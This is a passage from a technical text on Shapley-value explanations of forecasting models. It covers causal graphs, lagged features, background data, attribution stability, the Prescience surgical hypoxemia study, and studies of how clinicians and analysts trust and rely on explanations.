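An arrow from load to temperature is clearly wrong, but the right direction is much less obvious for pairs such as electricity prices and reservoir levels. The forecast and the sum of the credits are the same in every row, so checking them can't expose a wrong arrow.

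Leaving out an arrow also changes the attributions. Without the arrow from temperature to load, Shapley Flow would assign the full 46 to other influences on load. Adding an arrow between two unrelated features does less harm when the software estimates the strength of each arrow, because it can estimate a strength near zero for the unneeded one.

Asymmetric Shapley values lack this protection, because they use the order itself. Heskes and colleagues show this with a function of two independent inputs that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. When the output is 1, each input normally gets ¼. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½.

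A missing confounder causes a different error. Suppose the price model learns that each gigawatt of load adds €2 to the price, but load itself adds only €1.50. The other 50 cents come from something unrecorded that tends to accompany high load but isn't a result of cold weather. Shapley Flow would give temperature €40 when its true effect was €30, because an error in one arrow affects the attributions of everything upstream. Double machine learning has the same weakness, as the estimate for discounts showed.

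Schreyer and colleagues tested their graph. A causal graph implies that, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its consequences can give us more information about it. The graph for French prices has 352 implications of this kind, and the data contradicted 219 of them.

They accepted the graph anyway, because it did better than all 50 random graphs they made by shuffling the variables' positions. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues developed this test in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) because analysts otherwise have no way to judge how many contradictions are too many. In their evaluation, the test didn't reject the true graphs and was likely to reject wrong ones.

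Still, people who know that weather affects demand, and not the reverse, can easily draw a graph that does better than shuffled ones. With about 50,000 hours of data, the tests can detect dependencies too small to matter, which may explain some of the 219 contradictions. Others may come from missing variables such as corrosion. The comparison with shuffled graphs gives no reason to trust any particular arrow, so the estimates of indirect effects deserve less confidence than the models' high R² might suggest.

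Analysts can test how much the attributions depend on the graph by changing the arrows that experts disagree about and recalculating. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) does this with a census graph of 26 arrows, deleting and adding arrows one at a time and measuring how far the attributions move. An attribution that never moved would be a bad sign, according to the paper, because the causal information would have had no effect. Analysts who don't trust themselves to draw every arrow can instead give a rough order of groups of features, from which the software package *shapr* (2025) calculates asymmetric and causal Shapley values. For causal Shapley values, the user also states which groups have a hidden common cause.

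### Learning the graph from data

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to avoid the problem by learning the graph with the PC algorithm. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent, or become independent once some of the others are known. It then determines the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can.

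In the chain, temperature and price are correlated, but temperature adds no information about the price once load is known, so the algorithm would correctly remove the direct link between them. But the same pattern would appear if price influenced load and load influenced temperature, or if load influenced both. The algorithm can't distinguish these graphs, so it would leave the two remaining links undirected, even though anyone who knows what the variables mean could add the arrows.

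The algorithm can infer from the data the direction of arrows into a collider, such as bug reports in the renewal example. If two variables are related only once a third is known, it draws an arrow from each of them to the third.

Where the direction of some causal links remains undetermined, Ng and colleagues estimate the effects under each graph that fits the data and average them. They then weight each feature's Shapley value by its estimated total effect on the outcome, so a feature with no causal path to the outcome gets zero. This can remove credit from features that are merely correlated with the outcome. But an average over several graphs may not match any of them, and the method estimates the relations between features with linear regressions, which would miss the bend in the effect of temperature on French demand. A final step rescales the values so that they add up to the difference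 between the forecast and the average, which they would do even if the graph were wrong.

The PC algorithm also assumes that the data include every common cause. In the renewal data, it could easily have drawn an arrow between bug reports and renewal, because no recorded variable fully explains their correlation. A learned graph can't add a variable that nobody measured. It is most useful for finding links that the experts forgot or questioning ones they took for granted.

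## Forecasts built on past values

Causes often take time to act, so many forecasting models use past values as well as current ones. A lagged feature is the value of a variable at an earlier time, such as yesterday's demand or the rainfall two weeks ago. XGBoost treats each lag as a separate column, and TreeSHAP gives each column its own SHAP value.

### A disease warning from 30 days of weather

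In *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series*, Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues (2026) trained models to warn of mildew, a common grapevine disease, using daily records from one vineyard for 2020 to 2023. The disease labels are based on when growers applied fungicide, not on when the vines became infected. A new event begins on the first day with a positive label after at least five days without one. On days with no current event, the models estimate whether a new one will begin in three to seven days.

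Each day has 26 features. Four encode the date, and the rest are weather measurements, summaries such as seven-day rainfall, and a marker for missing days. The XGBoost model takes 30 days at once, or 780 columns. It was trained on only 452 overlapping examples from 2020 and 2021.

A plot with 780 bars is too crowded to read, so Dimitrovski and colleagues averaged the absolute SHAP value of each column over the 2023 test days. They then summed these averages by feature type and by lag.

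| Part of the input | Share of columns | Share of attribution | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity | 30.8% | 34.3% | 1.11 |
| Temperature | 26.9% | 28.7% | 1.07 |
| Calendar | 15.4% | 21.1% | 1.37 |
| Rainfall | 23.1% | 16.0% | 0.69 |
| 0–2 days ago | 10.0% | 9.3% | 0.93 |
| 3–6 days ago | 13.3% | 7.1% | 0.53 |
| 7–13 days ago | 23.3% | 14.3% | 0.61 |
| 14–29 days ago | 53.3% | 69.3% | 1.30 |

A group with many columns can have a large total even if each column matters little. The index corrects for this by dividing a group's share of the attribution by its share of the columns, so an index of 1 is average. Humidity has the largest total, but the calendar has the highest index. However, the index also depends on how many summaries the researchers chose to create. Adding a humidity average that repeats existing information would probably lower humidity's index without making humidity less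 important to the model.

Dimitrovski and colleagues decline to conclude from the last row that mildew depends on the weather two to four weeks earlier. The older lags may instead indicate the season, repeat information from other lags or reflect a regular spraying schedule.

Their other results support this caution. A baseline that used only the frequency of events in each calendar month detected six of the eight events in 2023, as many as the XGBoost model with all 26 features. With weather alone, XGBoost detected about four. Shortening the window to 14 days removed the lags that together had received 69% of the attribution, yet the model's AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.871. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) This comparison isn't exact, because changing the window also changes which days qualify as examples, but it suggests that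 the model relied heavily on lags that did not improve its forecasts.

### When past demand gets the credit for temperature

Many forecasting models use past values of the outcome, though the vineyard model doesn't use past disease labels. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's demand as 0.8 times today's demand plus 0.2 times tomorrow's temperature, all measured as differences from normal. If the background data average to normal, the base value is 0. Because the model is linear, each feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient times its difference from normal.

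Now suppose the temperature rises to 10 degrees above normal and stays there.

| Day being forecast | Forecast | Credit to the previous day's demand | Credit to temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hot day | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second hot day | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Fifth hot day | 6.7 | 4.7 | 2 |
| After a long hot spell | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| First normal day afterwards | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Demand settles at 10 above normal, because 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10. SHAP then attributes 8 of that 10 to the previous day's demand and only 2 to temperature, even though the heat caused the entire increase. On the first day of normal temperatures after the hot spell, SHAP attributes nothing to temperature.

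The SHAP value of 8 for today's demand correctly describes the model, which is what someone checking the data feed needs. If a faulty meter had recorded today's demand as normal, the forecast would have been 2 instead of 10. But past demand is an intermediate variable, like customer interactions in the renewal example, and it carries the effect of earlier temperatures. Tracing the 8 back one day splits it into 6.4 from yesterday's demand and 1.6 from today's temperature. After ten such steps, less than 1 of the original 10 is still attributed to past demand. A planner who wants to know why demand is high needs this longer account.

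In *ML-IAM v1.0*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained machine-learning models to imitate integrated assessment models, which are slow simulations of how economies, energy systems and emissions might develop up to 2100. Some of the machine-learning models used past outcomes as inputs and others did not. All of them received 42 assumptions, such as population, technology costs and the carbon price. XGBoost also received the outputs from the two previous time steps, usually five and ten years earlier. After the start of a scenario, these were its own earlier forecasts.

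For carbon dioxide emissions, XGBoost's most important feature was past emissions, followed by the carbon price. The carbon price was the most important feature in two neural networks that received no past outputs. Shin and colleagues write that a large attribution to a past output reflects the recursive set-up rather than an outside driver. The difference in rankings therefore doesn't mean that the models differ on the effect of climate policy.

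Leaving out past outcomes makes the explanation easier to interpret, and in this case it reduced accuracy only slightly. The R² was 0.975 for XGBoost, and 0.971 and 0.985 for the two networks. But a simulation's results follow from its assumptions, and the models had access to many of them. Real demand also depends on things nobody records, and yesterday's demand may be the best available sign of them, so a retailer that leaves it out could get a worse forecast.

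### Credit spread over near-identical lags

Neighbouring lags often contain almost the same information. Two consecutive seven-day averages share six of their seven days, and the dates 12 and 13 days ago indicate the season nearly equally well. If a model spreads a temperature effect of +6 evenly over 30 lags, each gets +0.2. A waterfall plot with ten rows might then combine most of these lags in the last row and show a single feature with a contribution of +1 near the top.

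Adding up the lags of each variable solves this if the signed values are added within each forecast before taking absolute values and averaging across forecasts. Suppose a model responds to the change in temperature since yesterday, with a coefficient of 5. If today is 10 degrees above normal and yesterday was 9, the two lags have SHAP values of +50 and −45, so together they raise the forecast by 5. Taking absolute values before adding gives 95, which makes temperature look far more influential than it was. Dimitrovski and colleagues took absolute values first, so their shares may be too high for variables whose lags partly cancel.

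Removing lags one at a time would understate their importance, as in the "1 OR 1" example. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two noisy copies of the same signal, correlated at 0.98. Removing each copy separately accounted for only about half of the accuracy lost when both were removed together, while the copies' Shapley values added up to about 104% of that loss. At a correlation of 0.20, the test showed no clear difference between the methods.

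### A base value from another period

The reference cases behind a base value may come from a period that no longer resembles the present. In the demand example, suppose the extra 10 degrees are permanent. With the old background data, an ordinary day would still get +8 for past demand and +2 for temperature. Demand would look unusually high in every daily explanation, even though that level had become normal.

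The sign of a contribution can also change. Suppose tomorrow will be only 5 degrees above the old normal, while today's demand is still 10 above its old normal. The forecast is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.

| Background data | Base value | Past demand | Temperature | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old period | 0 | +8 | +1 | 9 |
| Recent period | 10 | 0 | −1 | 9 |

Both signs are correct, because tomorrow will be warm by the old standard and cool by the new one. But a manager who asks why the forecast is lower than last week's needs the second row. An analyst using interventional SHAP can produce that row by replacing the background data.

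Updating the background data changes what the forecast is compared with, but it doesn't change the model. If customers now respond differently to heat, the model's 0.2 is out of date, and the SHAP values will accurately explain an outdated forecast. With seasonal data, the choice of background period also matters, because a background of the last 90 days would compare an early autumn forecast mainly with summer.

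### Explanations for different horizons

A forecast for next week can have a different explanation from a forecast for tomorrow, even if they predict the same value. Suppose the hot spell continues and the weather forecast is correct. The demand model feeds each day's forecast into the next and predicts 10 above normal for every day.

| Days ahead | Credit to today's demand | Credit to temperatures from tomorrow onward |
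|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 7.9 |

Today's demand matters less at longer horizons because its effect shrinks by a fifth each day. These credits come from explaining the whole chain of forecasts. If an analyst applied SHAP only to the last step, past demand would get a credit of 8 at every horizon, but that credit would belong to the model's own forecast for the day before. This would also hide that the seven-day forecast depends mostly on the weather forecast.

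Other forecasters train a separate model for each horizon, and each model needs its own explanation. Dimitrovski and colleagues trained models for events one to three, three to seven, and five to ten days ahead, but their SHAP results cover only the three-to-seven-day horizon.

Zhao and colleagues propose TempShap, which calculates a Shapley value for every combination of feature, lag and forecast step. Averaging the absolute values in different ways shows when in the past a feature mattered and how much it mattered at each forecast step. In one test on artificial data, the outcome depended on one feature at lag positions 8 to 11 and on another at positions 16 to 19. TempShap estimated the centres of these ranges as 9.7 and 17.0, close to the true 9.5 and 17.5.

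They also used real data on weather, transformer temperatures and exchange rates, with 24 past steps and 24 forecast steps. They measured how many forecast steps it took for the ranking of features to closely match the ranking for all 24. For the weather data, this took 16 steps with one neural network and 17 with another, but only two with a linear model. A ranking based on the first few hours could therefore be misleading for the rest of the day.

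TempShap explains a forecast's squared error, which is known only after the outcome, rather than the forecast itself. It credits each input with reducing or increasing that error. In the demand example, if the forecast of 10 proves correct, its squared error is 0, whereas a forecast of 0 would have had a squared error of 100. The Shapley formula divides this improvement into +80 for past demand and +20 for temperature. If demand unexpectedly returns to normal instead, the two errors are swapped and the credits become −80 and −20, although neither the inputs nor the forecast changed.

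This makes the method suitable for reviewing past errors but not for explaining tomorrow's forecast to a planner. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of neural network and a linear model, so how well it works with tree ensembles is unknown. TreeSHAP gives tree models a value for each feature and lag, but an analyst has to repeat the calculation for each horizon.

### Why the average forecast changed

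A company may also want to know why its average forecast is higher this year than last. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides such a change among shifts in the makeup of the data. It keeps the model the same and applies the Shapley formula to proportions of cases instead of feature values.

For example, suppose a decision tree forecasts sales of 100 on a cool day, 120 on a hot day without a promotion and 160 on a hot day with one. Last year, 20% of days were hot, and 25% of those had a promotion. This year, the figures are 40% and 50%, so the average forecast rises from 106 to 116.

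| Order of changes | After the first change | After both | Credit to more hot days | Credit to more promotions on hot days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot days first | 112 | 116 | +6 | +4 |
| Promotions first | 108 | 116 | +8 | +2 |
| Average | | | +7 | +3 |

The second proportion covers only hot days because the tree splits on promotions only within the hot-day branch. Since each proportion is calculated within a group, the analyst can change one without changing the others. If the method instead used the share of all days that were both hot and had a promotion, raising that share would force another to fall, and the analyst would have to decide which.

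For a tree ensemble, Bewley and colleagues explain the change using the questions in just one of its trees. The other trees use different questions, so the ensemble's average forecast within each leaf of the chosen tree may also change. The method reports this part of the change as unexplained. It repeats the calculation for every tree and keeps the tree that leaves the least unexplained.

The study applied this method to a random forest that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant. The average predicted probability was 25.3 percentage points lower for cases reported after January 1989 than for those reported in that month. The worst tree left 31.2% of this change unexplained, and the best left 0.4%. According to the best tree, most of the fall came from a larger share of cases with low scores for normal nucleoli (structures inside the cell nucleus).

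In a broader test on 250 changes between US states and years in census data, the unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model. But another tree might explain almost as much using different splits, especially if the features are correlated.

### Refitting the model

Forecasters often retrain their models monthly or even nightly, and the explanations can change more than the forecasts. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, describe how gradient boosting contributes to this. When two features are nearly identical, the first tree may split on one of them because of a tiny numerical difference. The next tree is trained on the remaining errors, which slightly favour the same feature. Over many trees, that feature gets most of the credit, although the other would have worked just as well.

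Caraker and colleagues measured stability by training models repeatedly and calculating the rank correlation between their global SHAP rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical. One dataset describes breast tumours with 30 features, many of which measure size in slightly different ways.

| Data | One tuned XGBoost model | Average over independently trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, correlation 0.9 within groups | 0.958 | 0.977 |
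| Breast tumours | 0.376 | 0.925 |

Every repetition on the tumour data used the same training cases, so the low value of 0.376 came entirely from randomness in training and tuning. The artificial data had groups with clearly different effects, which made most of the ranking easy to reproduce. A single model with about 15,000 trees was even less stable on the artificial data, at 0.938, so making the model larger didn't help.

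In the right-hand column, Caraker and colleagues averaged the SHAP values of up to 30 models with similar accuracy but different settings. Averaging models that differed only in their random seed worked equally well on the artificial data and somewhat less well on the tumours. Because SHAP values are additive, the averaged values explain the average of the models' forecasts and may not describe any single model. A company that uses them should therefore also use the averaged forecast.

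Lags are the kind of near-identical features that cause this problem. Dimitrovski and colleagues calculated SHAP values for only one random seed and say that their analysis doesn't measure how much the attributions vary. With another seed, the credit could have been distributed differently over the 30 days.

The top of a feature ranking can be more stable than the rest. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared 190 pairs of training runs for each type of model, using 47 features. For two kinds of tree ensemble, the rank correlation over all features was between 0.76 and 0.79, partly because many unimportant features changed places from run to run. The overlap between the top five features was 0.80 and 0.76, measured as the number of features shared divided by the number that appeared in either list. Sharing four of five features would give 0.67,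 so the lists usually differed by at most one feature. Between different types of model, the average overlap was only 0.44.

Agreement between seeds doesn't guarantee that an explanation will hold in another year. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026), an audit of field trials over several years, compared how well explanations agreed for two kinds of effect. Agreement was better for the same kind in every target year from 2020 to 2024, but for 2019 the order reversed with all five XGBoost seeds.

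### Resampling the background data

SHAP values can change even if nobody retrains the model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the case fixed and repeated the explanation with five random samples of 100 background cases each. In one example, a neural network rejected a loan application with high confidence. In one run, the three main reasons were the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while in another they were savings, the checking account and credit history.

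Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement on small datasets, and repeating the explanation caused more on large ones. They used general-purpose SHAP methods, which sample the sets of known features as well as the background data. Interventional TreeSHAP accounts for all those sets exactly, so its results should vary less, but they still depend on the background sample. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) also found that larger background samples gave more stable values and rankings, and suggested considering the whole training set. It tested only one deep-learning model on one dataset.

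The choice of background sample matters more for time series. In the demand example, suppose daily demand has a standard deviation of 5. With 100 randomly chosen background days, the SHAP value of past demand would vary from one sample to another with a standard deviation of about 0.4. If temperature varies independently from day to day, demand on neighbouring days has a correlation of 0.8, so 100 consecutive days estimate average demand only about as precisely as 11 random ones. Using consecutive days would therefore raise the standard deviation to about 1.2. They may still be the right choice for a comparison with recent conditions, but they represent the whole period poorly.

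### Intervals for individual SHAP values

Repeated training shows how much an explanation varies, but it doesn't directly give a margin of error for one person's SHAP value. Some methods calculate intervals for a fixed model, so they leave out uncertainty about the model itself. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel, 2025) proposes RuleSHAP, a method that includes this uncertainty. According to RC Trust's *Making shapley values useful for scientific inference*, Fokkema presented RuleSHAP at a conference in September 2026 as a way to use Shapley values for scientific inference.

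RuleSHAP first uses a random forest to generate simple rules, such as "over 50 and male". It then fits a regression with these rules and the original features as inputs. The regression is Bayesian, so it produces many plausible sets of coefficients instead of one. RuleSHAP calculates a person's SHAP values for each set, and the middle 95% of the results for a feature form its credible interval. If the interval includes 0, it is unclear from the data whether the feature raised or lowered the person's forecast.

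Using the same outcomes to create the rules and estimate their coefficients would make the intervals too narrow, so RuleSHAP creates the rules from simulated outcomes that vary around the forest's initial predictions.

Spadaccini and colleagues used RuleSHAP to forecast blood pressure and cholesterol for 10,000 people in a Dutch health study. As a check, they added four features of random noise, and none received a SHAP value clearly different from 0. In simulations, RuleSHAP also flagged noise less often than two other Bayesian methods and detected real effects more often. With small samples, however, it missed a purely curved effect that a random forest detected.

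These intervals describe RuleSHAP's own model, so they don't apply to the SHAP values of an existing XGBoost forecast. The regression for numerical outcomes also assumes independent errors, but in daily demand data one day's error often carries over to the next, which could make the intervals too narrow.

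## Low-oxygen warnings in surgery and how people read the plots

Prescience was an early system that forecast low blood oxygen during surgery and showed anaesthesiologists which factors had raised or lowered each forecast. It relied heavily on recent blood oxygen readings, much as the demand model relied on lagged demand. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues also tested whether doctors made better forecasts with its help (*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, posted in 2017 and published in 2018).

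### Data, model and display

The data came from 53,126 procedures at two hospitals between May 2012 and June 2014. Monitors supplied minute-by-minute readings such as heart rate, blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and hospital records provided data on drugs, laboratory results, notes and patient details. The researchers defined hypoxemia, or low blood oxygen, as a saturation of 92% or lower.

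The researchers trained two XGBoost models. One used 3,797 features known before surgery to forecast whether hypoxemia would occur at any time during the operation. The other used 3,905 features to forecast whether it would occur in the next five minutes, and was trained on about 8 million moments from past operations. Many features summarized the same measurement over different periods. The researchers grouped the summaries of each measurement, so doctors saw a single contribution for blood oxygen instead of several overlapping ones.

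Prescience estimated interventional Shapley values by sampling sets of known features, rather than using TreeSHAP. Its background data were 20 typical cases chosen to represent the whole dataset. Computing an explanation took less than five seconds.

The display converted the log-odds contributions into multipliers of the odds. One example is a 57-year-old liver cancer patient with a body mass index of 34.

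| Factor | Multiplies the odds of hypoxemia by |
|---|---|
| Normal pulse | 0.75 |
| Low tidal volume (gas exhaled per breath) | 1.4 |
| High BMI | 1.9 |
| All other factors | 1.2 |
| Together | 2.4 |

The patient's forecast odds were 2.4 times the typical odds. Purple marked the factors that raised the forecast, and green marked those that lowered it.

A second display showed the forecast over an hour of another operation. The forecast risk rose suddenly, mostly because of a drop in tidal volume. The patient's oxygen fell soon afterwards, which supports the forecast but doesn't confirm that the low tidal volume caused the fall. The low volume could have been only a sign of another problem that lowered the patient's oxygen.

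### Five anaesthesiologists and 721 forecasts

Five practising anaesthesiologists tested Prescience on recordings of past operations. They estimated the risk of hypoxemia as a multiple of the normal risk, such as 3.4 times. The test had 198 cases to judge before surgery and 523 moments to judge during it. The researchers split these in half. Three doctors had Prescience's help with one half and the other two had its help with the rest, so nobody judged the same case both with and without help.

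The moments during surgery were hard to judge. In each one, the patient's oxygen had stayed at 95% or above for ten minutes, and the doctors had to estimate how likely it was to fall to 92% or lower within the next five minutes.

| AUROC | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time in the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

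In a press release, the University of Washington (2018) said that Prescience improved doctors' predictions by 16 percent before surgery and 12 percent during it. These figures match the differences in AUROC (0.76 − 0.60 and 0.78 − 0.66), a measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. They don't mean that doctors got 16 or 12 percent more cases right.

The improvement is large, but the score alone could account for all of it, because the doctors always saw the score and the explanation together. A doctor who ignored the coloured bars and copied the score would have reached 0.83 and 0.81, which is better than the doctors did with both. Lundberg and colleagues point out that when doctors moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The bars might even have encouraged some of these changes. Separating the two effects would have required a third condition,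 with the score but no explanation.

The researchers also trained a model to imitate the doctors' unaided estimates and compared its most important features with those of Prescience. Prescience depended strongly on recent oxygen readings, while the doctors seemed to give other signs, such as exhaled carbon dioxide and ventilation pressure, about as much weight as oxygen. A score that gave more weight to the oxygen readings could have improved the doctors' estimates even if they never learned why it differed from their own.

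*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed a later clinical project over time. The project's developers had expected to need SHAP or a similar method to win clinicians' trust. Instead, the clinicians used a graph of the model's predictions for successive five-second windows, and took the predictions into account even when they disagreed with them. The team concluded that the output had convinced the clinicians without any explanation of how the model worked.

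### From 15% to 30% of events

Lundberg and colleagues estimate that doctors could anticipate 30% of hypoxemia events with Prescience, up from 15% without it. They assume the 15% figure for current practice, counting events that doctors foresee while oxygen is still at 95% or above. They get the 30% by applying the results of the real-time test to that assumption, presumably by comparing doctors with and without Prescience at the same false-alarm rate.

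They then extend the estimate to the 30 million operations in the United States each year and get 2.4 million more anticipated events. If 2.4 million is 15% of all events, there are about 16 million events a year, or roughly one for every two operations. The 2.4 million figure therefore depends on how often hypoxemia occurs at other hospitals as well as on the assumed 15%, and the data came from only two hospitals, one of them a major trauma centre.

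The test conditions also differed from those in an operating room. About a third of the test moments came just before a fall in oxygen, a much higher share than in ordinary surgery. If doctors caught 30% of events and raised a false alarm at 5% of the other moments, they would give three correct warnings for every false one in the test. At the same rates, if only 1% of moments came before an event, they would give more than 16 false alarms for every correct warning. The doctors in the test also had only recorded data, and might have judged better with the patient in front of them.

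### What "modifiable" assumes

The paper says a large portion of the additional events may be preventable, because 20% of Prescience's risk prediction comes from drugs and settings the anaesthesiologist controls. The press release goes further, saying doctors could "anticipate and prevent" 2.4 million more cases.

The 20% is a share of the model's prediction, so it doesn't show what share of low-oxygen events the doctor could have prevented by acting differently. A factor is modifiable in a useful sense only if changing it would also change the patient's risk. That is the last of the three claims in the renewal example, and it needs evidence beyond SHAP values.

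Anaesthesiologists can change inspired oxygen, the share of oxygen in the gas a patient breathes in, within seconds. In Prescience, the forecast risk rises when inspired oxygen is below 40%, as expected, but it also rises at high levels. Lundberg and colleagues think remaining confounding could explain the second pattern. Doctors may give more oxygen to patients who are already in difficulty, much as the sales staff gave larger discounts to customers who seemed less interested. A doctor who read the high setting as a cause of the risk might turn the oxygen down for the patients who need it most.

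The forecasts made before surgery also depended on which of the two hospitals the patient was in. The trauma centre treats more patients who are prone to hypoxemia, so knowing the hospital helps predict it, but transferring a patient to the other hospital would not change the injuries that raise their risk.

Treatment also affects the forecasts. Doctors intervene constantly during surgery, so the model learned the risk under usual care, and a low forecast may depend on the doctor continuing to act. The researchers hoped the explanations would help doctors notice when a forecast depended on their own actions, but did not test whether doctors could do this.

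### Surgical warnings since 2018

In 2018 the University of Washington said that Prescience "isn't quite ready" for operating rooms. The team planned to improve the interface and add other conditions, such as low blood pressure. The paper called for trials during live operations.

*Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, a review, describes another group's randomised trial of a system that uses the shape of the arterial pressure wave to warn of low blood pressure. Patients had a median of 8.0 minutes of low blood pressure with the system and 32.7 minutes with standard care. This is much stronger evidence of practical benefit than a test on recordings, because it measures what happened to patients. But the trial tested a different model for a different condition, and it doesn't support Prescience's explanations.

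Some hospitals now use risk models routinely before surgery. According to *Unveiling the Algorithm*, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center runs a gradient boosting model every week within its electronic records to forecast deaths and major heart problems after surgery. Research on hypoxemia still relies largely on past records. In *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2026) developed a model for children from such records and tested it on data from outside the original set.

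### More confidence without more accuracy

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how data scientists use explanation tools. Many of them over-trusted the explanations, especially those from widely used tools, according to *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023). The review warns that people tend to take SHAP's plots at face value, and that someone who has spent a long time building a model may accept an explanation more readily if it matches what they already believed.

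Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested whether explanations improve decisions in a large experiment that used a "placebo explanation" as a control, reported in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. Real feature attributions gave people only a marginal benefit and in some cases led to worse decisions.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed test of Shapley values with people who review risky cases for a living. Several of the researchers work at Feedzai, whose fraud-review system they used for part of the study. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. They saw a model's score either with a bar chart of Shapley values and short written reasons derived from them, or with no explanation. They then decided whether each case was a risk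 and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

The study compared eight definitions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in unknown features. The table gives the results for four of them as odds ratios, where 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| How unknown features get their values | Odds of a correct decision | Odds of higher confidence |
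|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) |
| Interventional, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 (0.82–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) |
| Observational | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) |
| Fixed at the average | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) |

None of the eight versions clearly improved accuracy. Three clearly raised confidence: the last two in the table and one based on counterfactuals, which are altered cases that would get a different prediction. But the accuracy intervals are wide, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm. For example, if people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the interval for observational SHAP would allow an accuracy of about 73% to 85% with one.

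Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the extra confidence as a warning sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine too readily. Their concern is reasonable, but confidence isn't the same as reliance, since an analyst can be just as confident when overruling a score as when following it.

Participants tended to be less confident when an explanation concentrated the credit on a few features, although designers often assume that such explanations are easier to use. They rated the version that samples each unknown feature separately as the clearest, even though it ignores every correlation between those features, so clarity is a poor guide to choosing a version.

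### Trust and reliance

Reliance is how people act on a system's forecasts, as distinct from how much they say they trust it. Good reliance means following correct forecasts and overriding wrong ones. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust explained at most 24% of the variation in reliance. Those who relied on the model too much or too little mostly had very high or very low trust. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite a similar result from Nagendran and others, who found no correlation between how useful clinicians said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

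Much of the favourable evidence on explanations nevertheless comes from self-reports. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians five patients whom a model had rated as high-risk. Each participant saw three kinds of explanation: each feature's contribution to the forecast, changes that would lower the forecast, and rules under which the model would very probably make the same forecast. The feature contributions, calculated with a method related to SHAP called Integrated Gradients, increased self-reported trust and understanding the most.

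Brown and colleagues also measured influence directly by asking participants to rank the five most important features before and after each explanation. The contributions again had the strongest effect, though a changed ranking isn't necessarily a better one. All five cases were realistic high-risk patients, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have helped clinicians reject a false alarm.

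Other studies of SHAP have similar limits. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians each reviewed three patients and rated the usefulness of SHAP's global plots at 4.5 out of 5 on average. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff liked SHAP plots partly because the top features matched their clinical experience. One said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Agreement with experience is a weak test of a model, since ad spend also looked like a plausible influence on renewals.

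Using SHAP explanations doesn't guarantee understanding them either. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* found that, after an hour of training, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their schedules. Those who looked more often tended to be more satisfied (correlation 0.46), although satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The study did not check whether the nurses read the explanations correctly. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) examined understanding more closely, giving 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians eight structured assessments each. But a clinician who understands a contribution may still not know whether to accept the forecast.

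Written explanations may have stronger effects than plots. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* that used explanations written by language models:

- Accuracy: clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction.
- Reliance: people relied more on the AI if they saw the explanation before forming their own view.
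- Confidence: the explanations made people more confident even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing.

DHInsights reports more favourable results for language-model explanations shown to physicians. Adding the explanations to the prediction made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, but the physicians' confidence more closely matched whether they were right. That would be useful, since a doctor who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can order another test. These explanations were free text about a diagnosis, so the results may not carry over to a sentence that only lists the three largest SHAP values. The results do support asking people for their own forecast before showing them the model's.

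### Do readers take contributions for causes?

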